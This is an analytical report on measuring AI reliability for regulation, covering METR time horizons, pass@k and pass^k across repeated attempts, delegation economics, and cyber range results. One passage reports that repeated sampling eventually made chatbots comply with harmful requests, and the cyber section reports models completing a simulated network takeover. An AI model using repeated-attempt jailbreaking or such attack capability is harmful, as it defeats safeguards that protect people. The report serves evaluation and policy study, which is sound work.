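Curves that differ in the tail can still be compared on tasks within the suite. In METR's March 2026 test on hidden task families, the shared-slope logistic performed best. The Weibull curve, most of the other logistic variants, and a local regression that assumes no particular shape came close behind.

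METR also tried a Cauchy curve, which has extremely thick tails, but did not list it among the close competitors. A Cauchy curve drawn through Opus 4.5's December figures gives a 10% horizon of nearly 1,000 hours and a 1% horizon longer than the age of the universe.

The next table covers Claude Opus 4.6. METR published both the horizons corrected for errors in the human task times and the percentage change from each correction, which together give the uncorrected horizons. The last column extends each uncorrected curve to 10% success.

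| Curve | 50% horizon | 50% horizon, corrected | 80% horizon | 80% horizon, corrected | 10% horizon, extrapolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slopes (METR's standard) | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours | 70 minutes | 76 minutes | 480 hours |
| Logistic with a 99.5% ceiling | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours | 77 minutes | 85 minutes | 340 hours |
| Logistic, one shared slope | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours | 96 minutes | 90 minutes | 115 hours |
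| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours | 68 minutes | 74 minutes | 125 hours |

The uncorrected horizons differ by a factor of about 1.4 at both 50% and 80%, and the correction brings the 50% horizons closer together. At 10% the curves differ by a factor of four. At 1% the horizons range from about 500 hours for the Weibull to about 27,000 hours for METR's standard curve. All four curves predicted unseen tasks about equally well, so the test cannot rule out either extreme. Every task in the test was shorter than 30 hours, and METR acknowledged that its data do not meaningfully constrain the long end of the curve.

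Results on very easy tasks can determine a fitted curve's estimate of success on long ones. When METR removed Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes from the data, the standard curve's 10% horizon fell from about 480 hours to below 100. If a system stopped making trivial mistakes, a regulator using that curve would conclude that it had become much less capable of long tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian tested two more flexible curves on METR's results for 26 AI systems. One is a spline, a smooth curve that can bend where difficulty stops rising with human time, and all the systems share it. The other adds item-response theory, which exam designers use to estimate students' ability and questions' difficulty together. It allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, and accounts for similarities within a family of tasks and between attempts at the same task. It therefore directly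 addresses the mixture that Ord warned about.

Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. Both new curves beat the shared-slope logistic on all twelve measures. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the three curves nearly coincided for the strongest systems. The advantage was clearest at success rates above 40%. None of the measures focused on success rates of 10% or 1%, so these results offer little help in choosing a curve for a leading system at low success rates.

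They also saw no reason why tasks longer than 30 hours should continue the pattern of shorter ones. Success rates could level off again beyond the end of the suite, as they do between 2 and 30 minutes. If 300-hour tasks were no harder for AI than 30-hour ones, a system that succeeded on 10% of attempts at 30-hour tasks would also succeed on 10% at 300 hours, and a logistic curve fitted to the current tasks would not predict this. If success rates instead fell more steeply than the curve, it would overestimate success on the longer tasks.

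### What a regulator could learn today

Success on tasks well beyond the 50% horizon is better documented for older systems, because their horizons are far below 30 hours. For eight-hour tasks, Ord's model, which assumes a constant failure rate, predicts that Claude 3.7 Sonnet will succeed 0.4% of the time, while METR's logistic curve predicts 11%. The suite includes tasks that can test these predictions, and Hamilton's results are evidence against the 0.4% figure. A regulator can therefore reject a constant failure rate with some confidence, at least for software tasks.

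The curves that use roughly the same shape for every system give a usable range for the 10% horizon. The Weibull with a k of 0.6 puts it at about 7 times the 50% horizon, and METR's shared-slope logistic puts it at about 14 times. A system with a 50% horizon of five hours would then have a 10% horizon of roughly 35 to 70 hours. For the 1% horizon, the multiples are 23 and about 240, a range too wide for a legal limit.

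Counting successes on long tasks avoids these extrapolations. Cotra wrote that METR's suite had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. These counts show that Opus 4.6 can do much of the suite's longest software work, whatever the shape of the curve, but not how it would perform on 40-hour tasks.

To measure success at 40 hours, evaluators would need many different tasks of about that length. With 100 tasks and one attempt at each, a system with a true average success rate of 5% would score ten or more successes only about 3% of the time. A system with a true rate of 20% would score ten or fewer less than 1% of the time. METR had only 31 long tasks in January, and three successes in 31 would be compatible with any true rate from about 2% to 26%.

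Repeating the same tasks would add little to an estimate of the average success rate. GPT-5's attempts at a task near its 50% horizon so often all succeeded or all failed that six attempts at one task provide no more information about the average than about 1.4 attempts at different tasks. Evaluators should add new tasks before repeating old ones, unless they need the success rate on one particular task.

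A 1% success rate would be as hard to establish as a 99% one. Evaluators would again need about 300 different tasks and almost perfect scoring. If a scoring program wrongly passed 1% of failures, a system that could do none of the tasks would appear to have a 1% success rate at every length, so its measured 1% horizon would have no limit. Staff would have to check each apparent success by hand.

Measuring how long people take to complete the tasks would be the largest expense. At the hourly rate Kwa and colleagues used for experts, paying one person to attempt each of 100 forty-hour tasks would cost about $574,000. METR typically has about four people attempt each task, which would raise the cost to $2.3 million. If the curve for human success rates held at 40 hours, about 85% of those attempts would fail, and at least half of the tasks would have no successful human attempt to time. Evaluators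 would have to pay for more attempts or rely on expert estimates.

Measuring a 10% horizon gets harder as systems improve. If a leading system's 50% horizon is now 40 hours, its 10% horizon would be about 300 to 550 hours on the two shared-shape curves, and evaluators would need tasks that take one person two to three months. They could more easily report each system's success rate on 40-hour tasks, since they could use the same tasks for every system.

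## What repeated attempts add

A system with a low average success rate on 40-hour tasks may have a small chance of succeeding at every task, or it may always succeed at a few and always fail at the rest. In the second case, further attempts would not solve any more tasks. To tell these cases apart, evaluators have to run the system many times on the same task.

GPT-5's results on METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours fall between the two extremes, with about a third of the tasks each in the "always", "sometimes" and "never" groups. If its success rate on the "sometimes" tasks is 50%, its average success rate on one attempt across all the tasks is also 50%. Ten attempts at each task would solve all of the "always" tasks, nearly all of the "sometimes" tasks and none of the "never" tasks, so pass@10, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, would be about 67%. Putting the 50%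 average into the pass@k formula instead gives 99.9%.

The formula goes wrong because retrying helps only on tasks where the outcome varies between attempts. A system that always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the other half has an average of 50%, and its pass@10 is also 50%. For any average, the formula gives the highest possible pass@k, which a system reaches only if its success rate is the same on every task.

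### Twenty attempts at 507 business tasks

The largest gaps between occasional and consistent success come from Thinkingbox, a test of office work published in August 2026 by researchers at Microsoft and several universities. Its 507 tasks come from online retail, hotel booking, car insurance and two internal support desks (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026, *One Success Isn't Reliability*). A customer might ask for a refund, or an employee might ask for access to a program. The AI system receives the company's policies, along with tools for reading and changing the company's records. It talks to a user simulated by another AI model, which reveals some facts only when asked.

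A program then compares the company's records with the one correct final state, and any attempt with a wrong, missing or extra change counts as a failure. On 30 tasks the system's final message must also meet a stated requirement. The test environment resets after every attempt, so systems cannot learn from their failures or be hampered by the damage they caused. Li and colleagues ran each of 18 models 20 times on every task.

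| Model | Average success rate, one attempt | pass@20 | pass^20 | Tasks never solved | Tasks always solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 79.09% | 47.53% | 106 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.12% | 30.62% | 45 | 128 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 71.01% | 46.89% | 147 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 93.89% | 17.60% | 31 | 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.09% | 56.21% | 15.53% | 222 | 70 |
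| o3-pro | 19.31% | 61.54% | 1.25% | 195 | 4 |

Claude Opus 5 ranks first on a single attempt and on pass^20, the chance that all 20 attempts succeed, but only ninth on pass@20. Kimi-K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranks first on pass@20 and sixth on the other two measures. Some differences, such as the one between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 on a single attempt, are small enough to be noise, but the 23-point gap between Kimi-K3 and GPT-6 Astra on pass@20 is far outside the margin of error.

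Kimi-K3 and GPT-6 Astra have almost the same average success rate. With either average, the pass@k formula predicts that 20 attempts at each task would solve all 507, but Kimi-K3 failed every attempt at 31 tasks and GPT-6 Astra at 147. GPT-6 Astra got the same result on all 20 attempts at three-quarters of the tasks, compared with only a fifth for Kimi-K3. A legal cutoff based on the average would treat the two systems alike, although someone who can retry gains much more from Kimi-K3. A 50% cutoff would also exempt o3-pro, which solved more than 300 of the tasks at least once.

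The pass^20 column slightly overstates how often models succeed on all 20 attempts. Li and colleagues calculate it by raising each task's observed success rate to the twentieth power, so a task with 19 successes out of 20 still adds 0.36 of a task to the total. Kimi-K3 succeeded on all 20 attempts at only 13.4% of tasks.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports the same pattern in ten attempts per task on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. One coding model, DeepSWE-preview, had an average success rate of 34.4%. Its pass@5 was 52.9%, while the formula predicts 88%, and its pass^5 was 15.5%, while the formula predicts 0.5%. Attempts at the same task still often diverged within the first few percent of an attempt and led to different solutions.

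Thinkingbox's pass@20 also assumes that someone can identify the successful attempt. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts and found that 81% ended normally after the system had changed the records, so many would have looked complete. In 43% of the failures, the system had made an extra, unwanted change. A company using these systems on live records would have to find the successful attempt without an answer key and undo the damage from the others. Hackers usually have neither problem when they test an exploit on their own copy of a program.

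Training can raise a system's average success rate without enabling it to do many new tasks. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B, another open-weight model, before and after extra training on similar business tasks. Its average rose from about 52% to 61%. With five attempts per task, the difference between the versions was no longer statistically significant, and with 20 it had almost disappeared. The training had mainly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve. If its average had started at 45%, a similar gain would have taken it over a 50% cutoff with little change in what a persistent user could get from it.

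### When "never" means "rarely"

A system that fails a task six times in a row may still be able to do it. If its success rate is p, the chance that six attempts all fail is (1 − p)^6, which is 5% when p is 39%. At 95% confidence, six failures in six attempts are therefore compatible with a success rate of up to 39%, and 20 failures in 20 attempts with a rate of up to 14%. Likewise, six successes in six attempts are compatible with a rate as low as 61%.

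These limits apply to one task at a time. GPT-5's success rate cannot be 39% on all of its "never" tasks, because at that rate it would fail all six attempts on only about one task in twenty. Low rates are much easier to miss. At a success rate of 5%, 74% of tasks would show no success in six attempts, and at 1%, 94% would.

The next table repeats the GPT-5 example with different success rates for the "never" tasks, keeping the "sometimes" tasks at 50%.

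| True success rate on "never" tasks | Average success rate, one attempt | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 67% | 67% |
| 1% | 50.3% | 70% | 88% |
| 5% | 51.7% | 80% | 99.8% |

METR's six attempts per task can hardly distinguish these cases, and the average success rate is nearly the same in each. Yet someone who made 100 attempts would fail on a third of the tasks in one case and on almost none in another. For a law concerned with cheap retries, the success rates on the hardest tasks matter most, but they are also the most difficult to measure.

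### How success grows with the number of attempts

Researchers have studied this growth with far more than 20 attempts, mostly on short problems. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examines why the share of tasks left unsolved across a whole test falls much more slowly than the chance that every attempt at any one task has failed. That chance should shrink exponentially, halving about every 14 attempts at a success rate of 5%. Earlier studies had found that the unsolved share instead follows a power law, so after k attempts it is roughly a × k^(−b), where a and b are constants. If b is 0.5, halving the unsolved share takes four times as many attempts, and halving it again takes another fourfold increase.

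Schaeffer and colleagues studied small language models attempting 128 maths problems and attempts to make leading chatbots comply with 159 harmful requests. For each problem and request, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts. Overall success grew slowly because a few tasks had tiny success rates. After k attempts, a system has probably solved most tasks with per-attempt success rates well above 1/k and few of those with rates well below it. The unsolved share is therefore close to the share of tasks with success rates below about 1/k, and it falls slowly if many tasks have rates near zero.

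They proved that the overall curve follows a power law with exponent b only if the density of tasks with success rate p is proportional to p^(b−1) as p approaches zero. One Llama model was an exception that supports this explanation. It eventually complied with every harmful request, so it had no group of very resistant requests, and the share of requests that had not yet succeeded fell faster than any power law. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same link between success rates near zero and slow growth.

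This link makes it possible to forecast pass@k from fewer attempts. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, tested forecasting methods against 10,000 actual attempts per problem. The usual method, which fits a straight line to the results on logarithmic scales and extends it, performed poorly, partly because the power law it assumes may appear only after many attempts. They estimated how success rates vary between problems, using a flexible curve (a beta distribution), and calculated pass@k from that. They also recommended spending most of the testing budget on the hardest problems, because distinguishing a 25% success rate from a 75% one barely helps predict the result after 1,000 attempts.

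A rough version of this calculation works for Thinkingbox. A beta distribution that matches Kimi-K3's average success rate and pass@20 predicts that the system would solve about 98% of the tasks within 100 attempts. The same method gives about 76% for GPT-6 Astra. The distributions predict that Kimi-K3 would succeed on all 20 attempts at about 14% of tasks and GPT-6 Astra at about 45%, close to the actual 13.4% and 45.6%. The forecasts for 100 attempts are less certain because they depend on success rates too low to measure with 20 attempts.

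A beta distribution also assumes that no task is impossible. Kazdan and colleagues require every success rate to lie strictly between 0 and 1, so their forecasts always approach 100% as attempts increase. The method can estimate how quickly rare successes accumulate, but it cannot show whether a model would ever succeed at a task it has always failed.

The forecast also assumes fresh attempts at a fixed success rate, so it doesn't cover systems or people that learn from earlier failures. A person who reads the error messages and adjusts the next attempt may succeed sooner than forecast. *Bank-World* (2026), a test with eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks, similarly cautions that its pass^k figures predict the results of new attempts only if those attempts are independent and use the same setup.

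### Failures that more attempts do not fix

Some failures have a cause that persists across attempts. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 97 industrial analysis tasks in October. For example, a system might have to check whether a measuring instrument is reliable before analysing its readings, and stop or use another method if it isn't. At comparable points in the work, the models chose correctly 92% of the time when they should have continued, but 19% of the time when they should have stopped or changed method.

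Each model attempted each task three times, and pass@3 ranged from 23% to 37%, so each model failed most tasks on all three attempts. Three failures are weak evidence about any one task, since they are compatible with a success rate of up to 63%. Similar failures across models are stronger evidence of a shared cause. On 18 tasks that required a change of method, the 13 models made 234 first attempts. Only six of these followed the correct route to the end, and 216 went on to calculate a result that a failed check had made invalid. Peng and colleagues count any such calculation as an error, even if the final report leaves it out. That is a strict standard, and in 15 of the 32 failures that experts reviewed, the report left out the invalid result or used an acceptable substitute.

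Changing the instructions sometimes helped. When Peng and colleagues told the models that justified stopping counted as completing the task, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose from 23% to 79% at points where it should not have continued, but fell from 82% to 67% at points where it should have. DeepSeek-v4-pro stayed at 23% where it should not have continued, although stating the rules explicitly helped it in a later experiment. A model that never succeeds in repeated attempts may therefore be failing only under one set of instructions, and someone determined to succeed would change the instructions instead of repeating the same attempt.

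Limits on each attempt can have a similar effect. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, varied both the number of attempts and the number of searches allowed in each. Some questions need two searches in sequence, such as finding out who directed a film and then the director's nationality. With only one search per attempt, a model can practically never answer such a question, however many times it tries, unless it already knows part of the answer. Even with five searches per attempt, a small model failed all 64 attempts at 23 of 100 such questions. Training by trial and error reduced that number to 19. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) makes a related distinction between unfinished and wrong attempts, and predicts pass@k for different limits on how much text a model may generate per attempt. A system that ran out of space might succeed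 with a larger allowance, while one that finished with a wrong answer may need something else.

An evaluator who makes 100 short attempts could miss a capability that would appear in ten longer ones, so a legal test that specifies a number of attempts would also have to specify the resources allowed for each.

### From short tasks to long ones

None of these tests closely resembles a 40-hour project. Thinkingbox tasks need about four to nine actions on average, depending on the type of business. The simulated user always cooperates, and each task has a single correct outcome. Thinkingbox results show that gains from retrying can differ widely even when averages are similar, but the size of those gains may not carry over to long tasks.

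*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks in four length groups, from under five minutes to two hours or more. Each model made three attempts per task with each of two supporting programs. On software tasks, the average score, with partial credit, fell from 0.90 in the shortest group to 0.44 in the longest. On document processing, it barely changed, from 0.74 to 0.71. The longest group starts at only two hours, and three attempts give little information about rare successes.

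Cotra counted about half of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours in the "sometimes" group for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with a third of the shorter tasks for GPT-5. Retrying would help most with tasks in this group, although the sample is small. Opus 4.6 may also be able to solve the five tasks it never solved, but too rarely for six or so attempts to show it.

Longer tasks could make the pass@k formula's error much larger. Suppose a 40-hour task has five eight-hour parts, and each part is equally likely to be one that a system always completes, completes half the time, or never completes. The average success rate for one attempt at the whole task is 0.5^5, or about 3%. At that rate, the formula gives a 96% chance of success within 100 attempts. But 87% of such tasks would contain at least one part that the system never completes, so no number of attempts could solve more than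 13% of them.

For the remaining 13%, retrying would take less work if someone could check each part and save what succeeded. If each of the five parts had a 50% success rate, restarting the whole task after every failure would take 32 attempts on average. Repeating only the failed part would take an average of two attempts per part, or about the work of two full attempts. Real projects rarely divide this neatly, and an early mistake may become visible only later. Even so, pass@k for whole attempts could greatly overstate the work needed for one success.

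Testing for rare success on long tasks would be expensive. If each attempt at a 40-hour task cost $574, a tenth of the expert's pay, making 20 attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $1.1 million. Ruling out a success rate of 5% or more on a single task would take 59 failures and cost about $34,000. Ruling out a rate of 1% or more would take 299 failures and cost about $172,000.

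## How reliable AI must be to be useful in research work

The usual argument for a cutoff of 50% or 80% is that a system that succeeds less often is of little use, so it has not yet replaced anyone's work. That claim can be tested at OpenAI, where researchers give AI agents jobs that would take a person several hours, and the company has estimated how often the agents finish them without anyone stepping in.

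### Agents at work inside OpenAI

The estimates come from OpenAI's report *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures.

| Estimated time for a person | Success without intervention, March | Success without intervention, October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

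Under a 50% cutoff, neither length of task would count, even in October. Yet researchers rely heavily on the agents. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, 62% more than in September. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's staff to have the best agents for three months.

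This suggests that agents are useful even at success rates below 50%. But much of the spending may go to shorter tasks, where agents probably succeed more often, and nobody in the survey had to give up a colleague.

OpenAI explained its method for judging success in an earlier report, published on 6 September under the same main title. An AI agent classified the outcome of each task and estimated how long a person would have taken. OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. The November comparison used an updated version of this method.

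Excluding uncertain outcomes probably raises the success rate, because vague or open-ended tasks are the hardest to judge. If a fifth of the two-to-four-hour tasks had uncertain outcomes, and agents succeeded on those half as often as on the rest, including them would lower the October figure from 46% to about 41%.

The September report also found that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention. Including those tasks therefore more than doubles the success rate. An employer benefits from both kinds of success, but a law on autonomy would count only the unaided successes. Anthropic publishes a figure that cannot be compared with OpenAI's, because it measures the share of work that Claude models lead under human supervision. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development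 in August, up from under 1% in February.

Success also depended on the kind of work. OpenAI estimated that between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training for problems and 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models. The average success rate for "research" therefore depends on how much of each kind of work researchers delegate.

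OpenAI cautioned that this mix may have changed. Suppose researchers delegated only these two kinds of work, with the success rates fixed at 79% and 25%. If monitoring grew from none of the work to 39% of it, the average would rise from 25% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. According to the September report, monitoring was among the categories of agent work that had grown notably since January, which is some evidence of such a shift. But researchers had also begun to delegate longer and higher-level tasks, which would lower the average. The doubling from 23% to 46% could therefore overstate or understate how much the agents improved.

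### The gap between benchmarks and delegated work

The same figures give rough time horizons for real work. The horizons in the table come from fitting METR's logistic curve to each month's two success rates, with each group of tasks placed at the midpoint of its range on a logarithmic scale (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours).

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
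| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| 10% | 7.6 hours | 61 hours | 8 times |

On these curves, the agents improved much more at occasional success on long tasks than at dependable success on short ones. Over seven months, a regulator tracking the 80% horizon would have seen almost no change, while one tracking the 10% horizon would have seen an eightfold increase.

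But only two of these horizons, 50% for October and 10% for March, fall within the data's two-to-eight-hour range, and two points cannot show whether the curve has the right shape. If the October success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes instead of 16, so worse results on long tasks would have made the agents look more reliable on short ones.

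In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) used internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He converted scores on ECI, Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks, into time horizons on METR's scale. At 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 times the real one at OpenAI and 41 times the real one at Google. The horizons projected in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, were 111 and 114 times the real ones.

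Faisal's article, which gave the real horizons of 16 and nine minutes, listed the two ratios without saying which company each belonged to. Naam's pairing gives projections of about 9 hours for OpenAI's models and 6 for Google's. The reverse pairing would give 11 and 5 hours. OpenAI's 16 minutes is an adjusted figure. Naam projected a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models available on 1 September. That is 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI, which implies an estimate of about 12 minutes.

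Naam attributes part of the gap to how testers choose tasks. Testers need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, which favours clear-cut problems over the messier work of a real job. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about its own models. Newsroom America reports that they do worse on tasks from employees than on the more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite.

One of the three objections his post addresses is that ECI may be the wrong index. A better index might change the projections, but it would not lengthen the horizons measured inside the companies. METR's direct measurements are also much longer than those horizons. It put the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an older system, at 70 minutes, four to eight times the companies' figures.

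Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of its rivals. Naam used little of Anthropic's data because the company has not published the kind of detail that OpenAI has. According to The Rundown AI, METR found in its November assessment that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. This does not settle the question, because a rate of improvement does not show how often researchers get what they asked for.

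The objection about impossible tasks matters most for a legal cutoff. Researchers may ask for things that nobody could deliver, such as a fix for a fault that does not exist. If 15% of requests are impossible, a perfect agent would succeed only 85% of the time, and an agent would need to succeed on 94% of the feasible requests to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, no agent could reach 80% at any task length. A 50% cutoff is less affected, because with 15% impossible requests an agent would need to succeed on only 59% of the feasible ones. Naam's ratios may therefore reflect the quality of the requests as well as the ability of the agents, and his 80% comparison is the most affected.

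### The success rate that makes delegation worthwhile

Naam's comparison shows that agents are far less dependable on real work than benchmarks suggest, but not that they need to reach 80% before they are worth using. Whether they are worth using depends on how much effort it takes to check their work and what happens if a failure goes unnoticed.

Suppose a task would take a person H hours, while instructing an agent and checking its work takes v hours. The checker always spots a failure and then does the task by hand. Delegating costs v hours every time and saves H hours with probability p, so it saves time on average if

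pH > v, or p > v/H

If an expert would need three hours for a task and 20 minutes to delegate it and check the result, an 11% success rate is enough to break even. For a 40-hour task that takes two hours to delegate and check, the break-even rate is 5%. If each attempt also costs a tenth of the expert's pay for the 40-hour task, that adds the equivalent of four hours and raises the rate to 15%, still well below 50%. Long tasks can thus be worth delegating at low success rates, provided checking takes a small share of the time an expert would need to do the work.

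Checkers also make mistakes. Let m be the share of failures they miss, and L the loss, in hours of work, from relying on a bad result. The average gain from delegating becomes pH − v − (1 − p)mL, which is positive when

p > (v + mL) / (H + mL)

The table applies this formula to a few cases.

| Checking | Loss from an unnoticed failure, relative to the task's length | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|
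| Catches every failure, takes a tenth of the task's length | Any | 10% |
| None | Same as the task | 50% |
| None | 4 times the task | 80% |
| None | 49 times the task | 98% |
| Catches 90% of failures, takes a tenth of the task's length | 49 times the task | 85% |

If nobody checks the work, an AI system breaks even at a 50% success rate when a failure loses as much value as a success adds, and at 80% when a failure loses four times as much. Neither rate is a general boundary between useful and useless systems.

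The case for a high cutoff is strongest for work where losses are large and failures are hard to see. In the note on the limits of time horizons, Thomas Kwa of METR applied the 98% figure to tasks where reliability is critical and results are hard to verify. Even at 98% reliability, an agent would complete 50 such tasks in a row without a failure only 36% of the time.

Kwa also argued that doubling a system's time horizon does not double the amount of work it automates. The system may need half as many human interventions, but it will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take more work. In the formula, a better system raises p but may also raise v. To find out whether it saves time overall, researchers would have to record how long people spend writing instructions, waiting for results and checking them.

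After METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% success is a low bar and that a chart built on it does not address reliable performance at all. Some commentators feared that the system had outgrown METR's tasks. Marcus replied that the same tasks would leave plenty of room for improvement if METR required 80% or 95% success.

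A reader commenting below the post argues that the value of a system that succeeds half the time depends on whether someone checks its work. If a person reviews each result before using it, the reader considers a 50% success rate transformative, because the person can keep the successes and discard the rest. If results go straight to a customer, the reader considers the same rate a disaster and thinks the system must succeed 95% to 99.9% of the time, depending on the field. In the formula, 95% and 99.9% correspond to losses of 19 and 999 times the length of the task.

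Most of the economic value of a system with a 10% or 50% success rate comes from work that people check, so the system is not operating fully on its own. A legislator who cares only about AI that replaces people without any review could reasonably set a high success rate as the cutoff. But if the law is also meant to cover what a system helps its users accomplish, a cutoff of 50% or 80% would miss much of that.

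### Mathematics, where one correct answer is enough

A correct proof stays correct however many failed attempts came before it. The failures use computing time and take effort to reject, but they do no other damage as long as someone recognises them. In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that benchmark scores do not show how much better one system is than another. For an ability such as making scientific breakthroughs, he considers any success at all transformative and a higher success rate a minor improvement.

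In a study published in early 2026, a Google DeepMind team led by Tony Feng ran an AI system called Aletheia on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. An automated checker narrowed the results to 212 candidate answers, which mathematicians then examined. The team reported the failures as well as the successes.

The mathematicians could grade 200 of the candidates. They found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. But 50 of the 63 answered a reading of the question that Erdős had not intended, often one that made it trivial. The remaining 13 answered the intended question. Five of them appeared to be new solutions, and the other eight solved problems that already had published solutions the database had missed.

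The system produced a useful answer to about 2% of the problems and an apparently new one to 0.7%. Under a rule that required 50% or 80% success, a system with this record would count as unable to do such work. Yet each of the five new solutions settled a question that had been listed as open, and their value did not depend on how the system did on the other 695 problems.

Checking answers was the bottleneck. Mathematicians examined about 16 candidates for every answer to a real question, and 42 for every new solution. The study does not estimate the time this took, but at three hours per candidate, they would have spent 636 hours, or about 127 per new solution. Without the automated checker, reading all 700 answers at that rate would have taken 2,100 hours. Improving the checker would save more expert time than a modest rise in the system's success rate.

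The 2% is an average, and the problems the system solved were probably the easier ones. A system like this can help a mathematician who wants progress on any open question, but it may be no help to one who needs an answer to a particular question.

Mathematicians can also ask for a formal proof, which a computer can check line by line, rejecting any step that does not follow. Checking then takes almost no human time, which removes most of the work of reviewing the 137 flawed answers. It would not have prevented the 50 misreadings, because the computer confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement. A person still has to confirm that this statement is the question Erdős asked. Finding out whether someone had already solved the problem also takes a separate search.

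OpenAI's release of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October 2026 shows the harm errors can do in proofs without that protection. The Rundown AI reports that the release included formal versions of many of the proofs. A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. It revised fourteen others the same day and made more corrections later in the month. When results build on each other, one missed failure can undermine several, so L in the formula can be much larger than the value of the proof that contains the mistake.

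An automatic checker can make an unreliable AI model part of a reliable system without human supervision. Suppose a model solves a given problem in 2% of attempts. If it were connected to a proof checker and left to keep trying, it would have a 95% chance of solving the problem within 149 attempts, assuming the attempts were independent, and nobody would have to look at the failures. The developer could then describe the combination as a reliable autonomous system, although the model itself had not changed. Whether a law treated the AI as reliable would therefore depend on whether it measured success per attempt or the success of the whole system, including the checker.

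Research that relies heavily on judgement is at the other extreme, because nobody has an automatic way to recognise good work. METR staff had to score AI-designed evaluations by hand. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 now reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Assessing a borderline design takes a lot of work, because an expert must go through it to see whether it would measure anything. Some OpenAI researchers interviewed for the November report complained about "AI slop" and poor research judgement, even as their use of agents rose.

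As checking the work comes to take nearly as long as doing it (v/H approaches 1), the success rate that makes delegation worthwhile approaches 100%. In that kind of research, an 80% success rate may be too low to save time, while 2% was enough for open problems in mathematics. A statute meant to identify useful systems would therefore be too strict for some 40-hour tasks and too lax for others if it set one success rate for all of them.

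## Cyber tests where a minority of attempts succeed

People who want the law to count rare success usually cite hacking. In recent tests, AI systems have tried to take over simulated company networks and have searched real software for security flaws. Many of these attempts fail. A failed break-in can alert the people defending a network, but nobody notices a failed search through a copy of a program.

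### The Last Ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. It has about 20 machines in four sections. The attacker starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

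In the summer, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, whose developer planned to let anyone download it. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 finished 1 of 10 attempts. By then, four closed models, which people can use only through their developers, had also finished, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. The Decoder, a news site, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, so Sol probably finished 7.

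| Model | Reported in 2026 | Attempts that finished | True success rates compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 | Up to 26% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Kimi K3 | July | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| Best closed model, probably GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |

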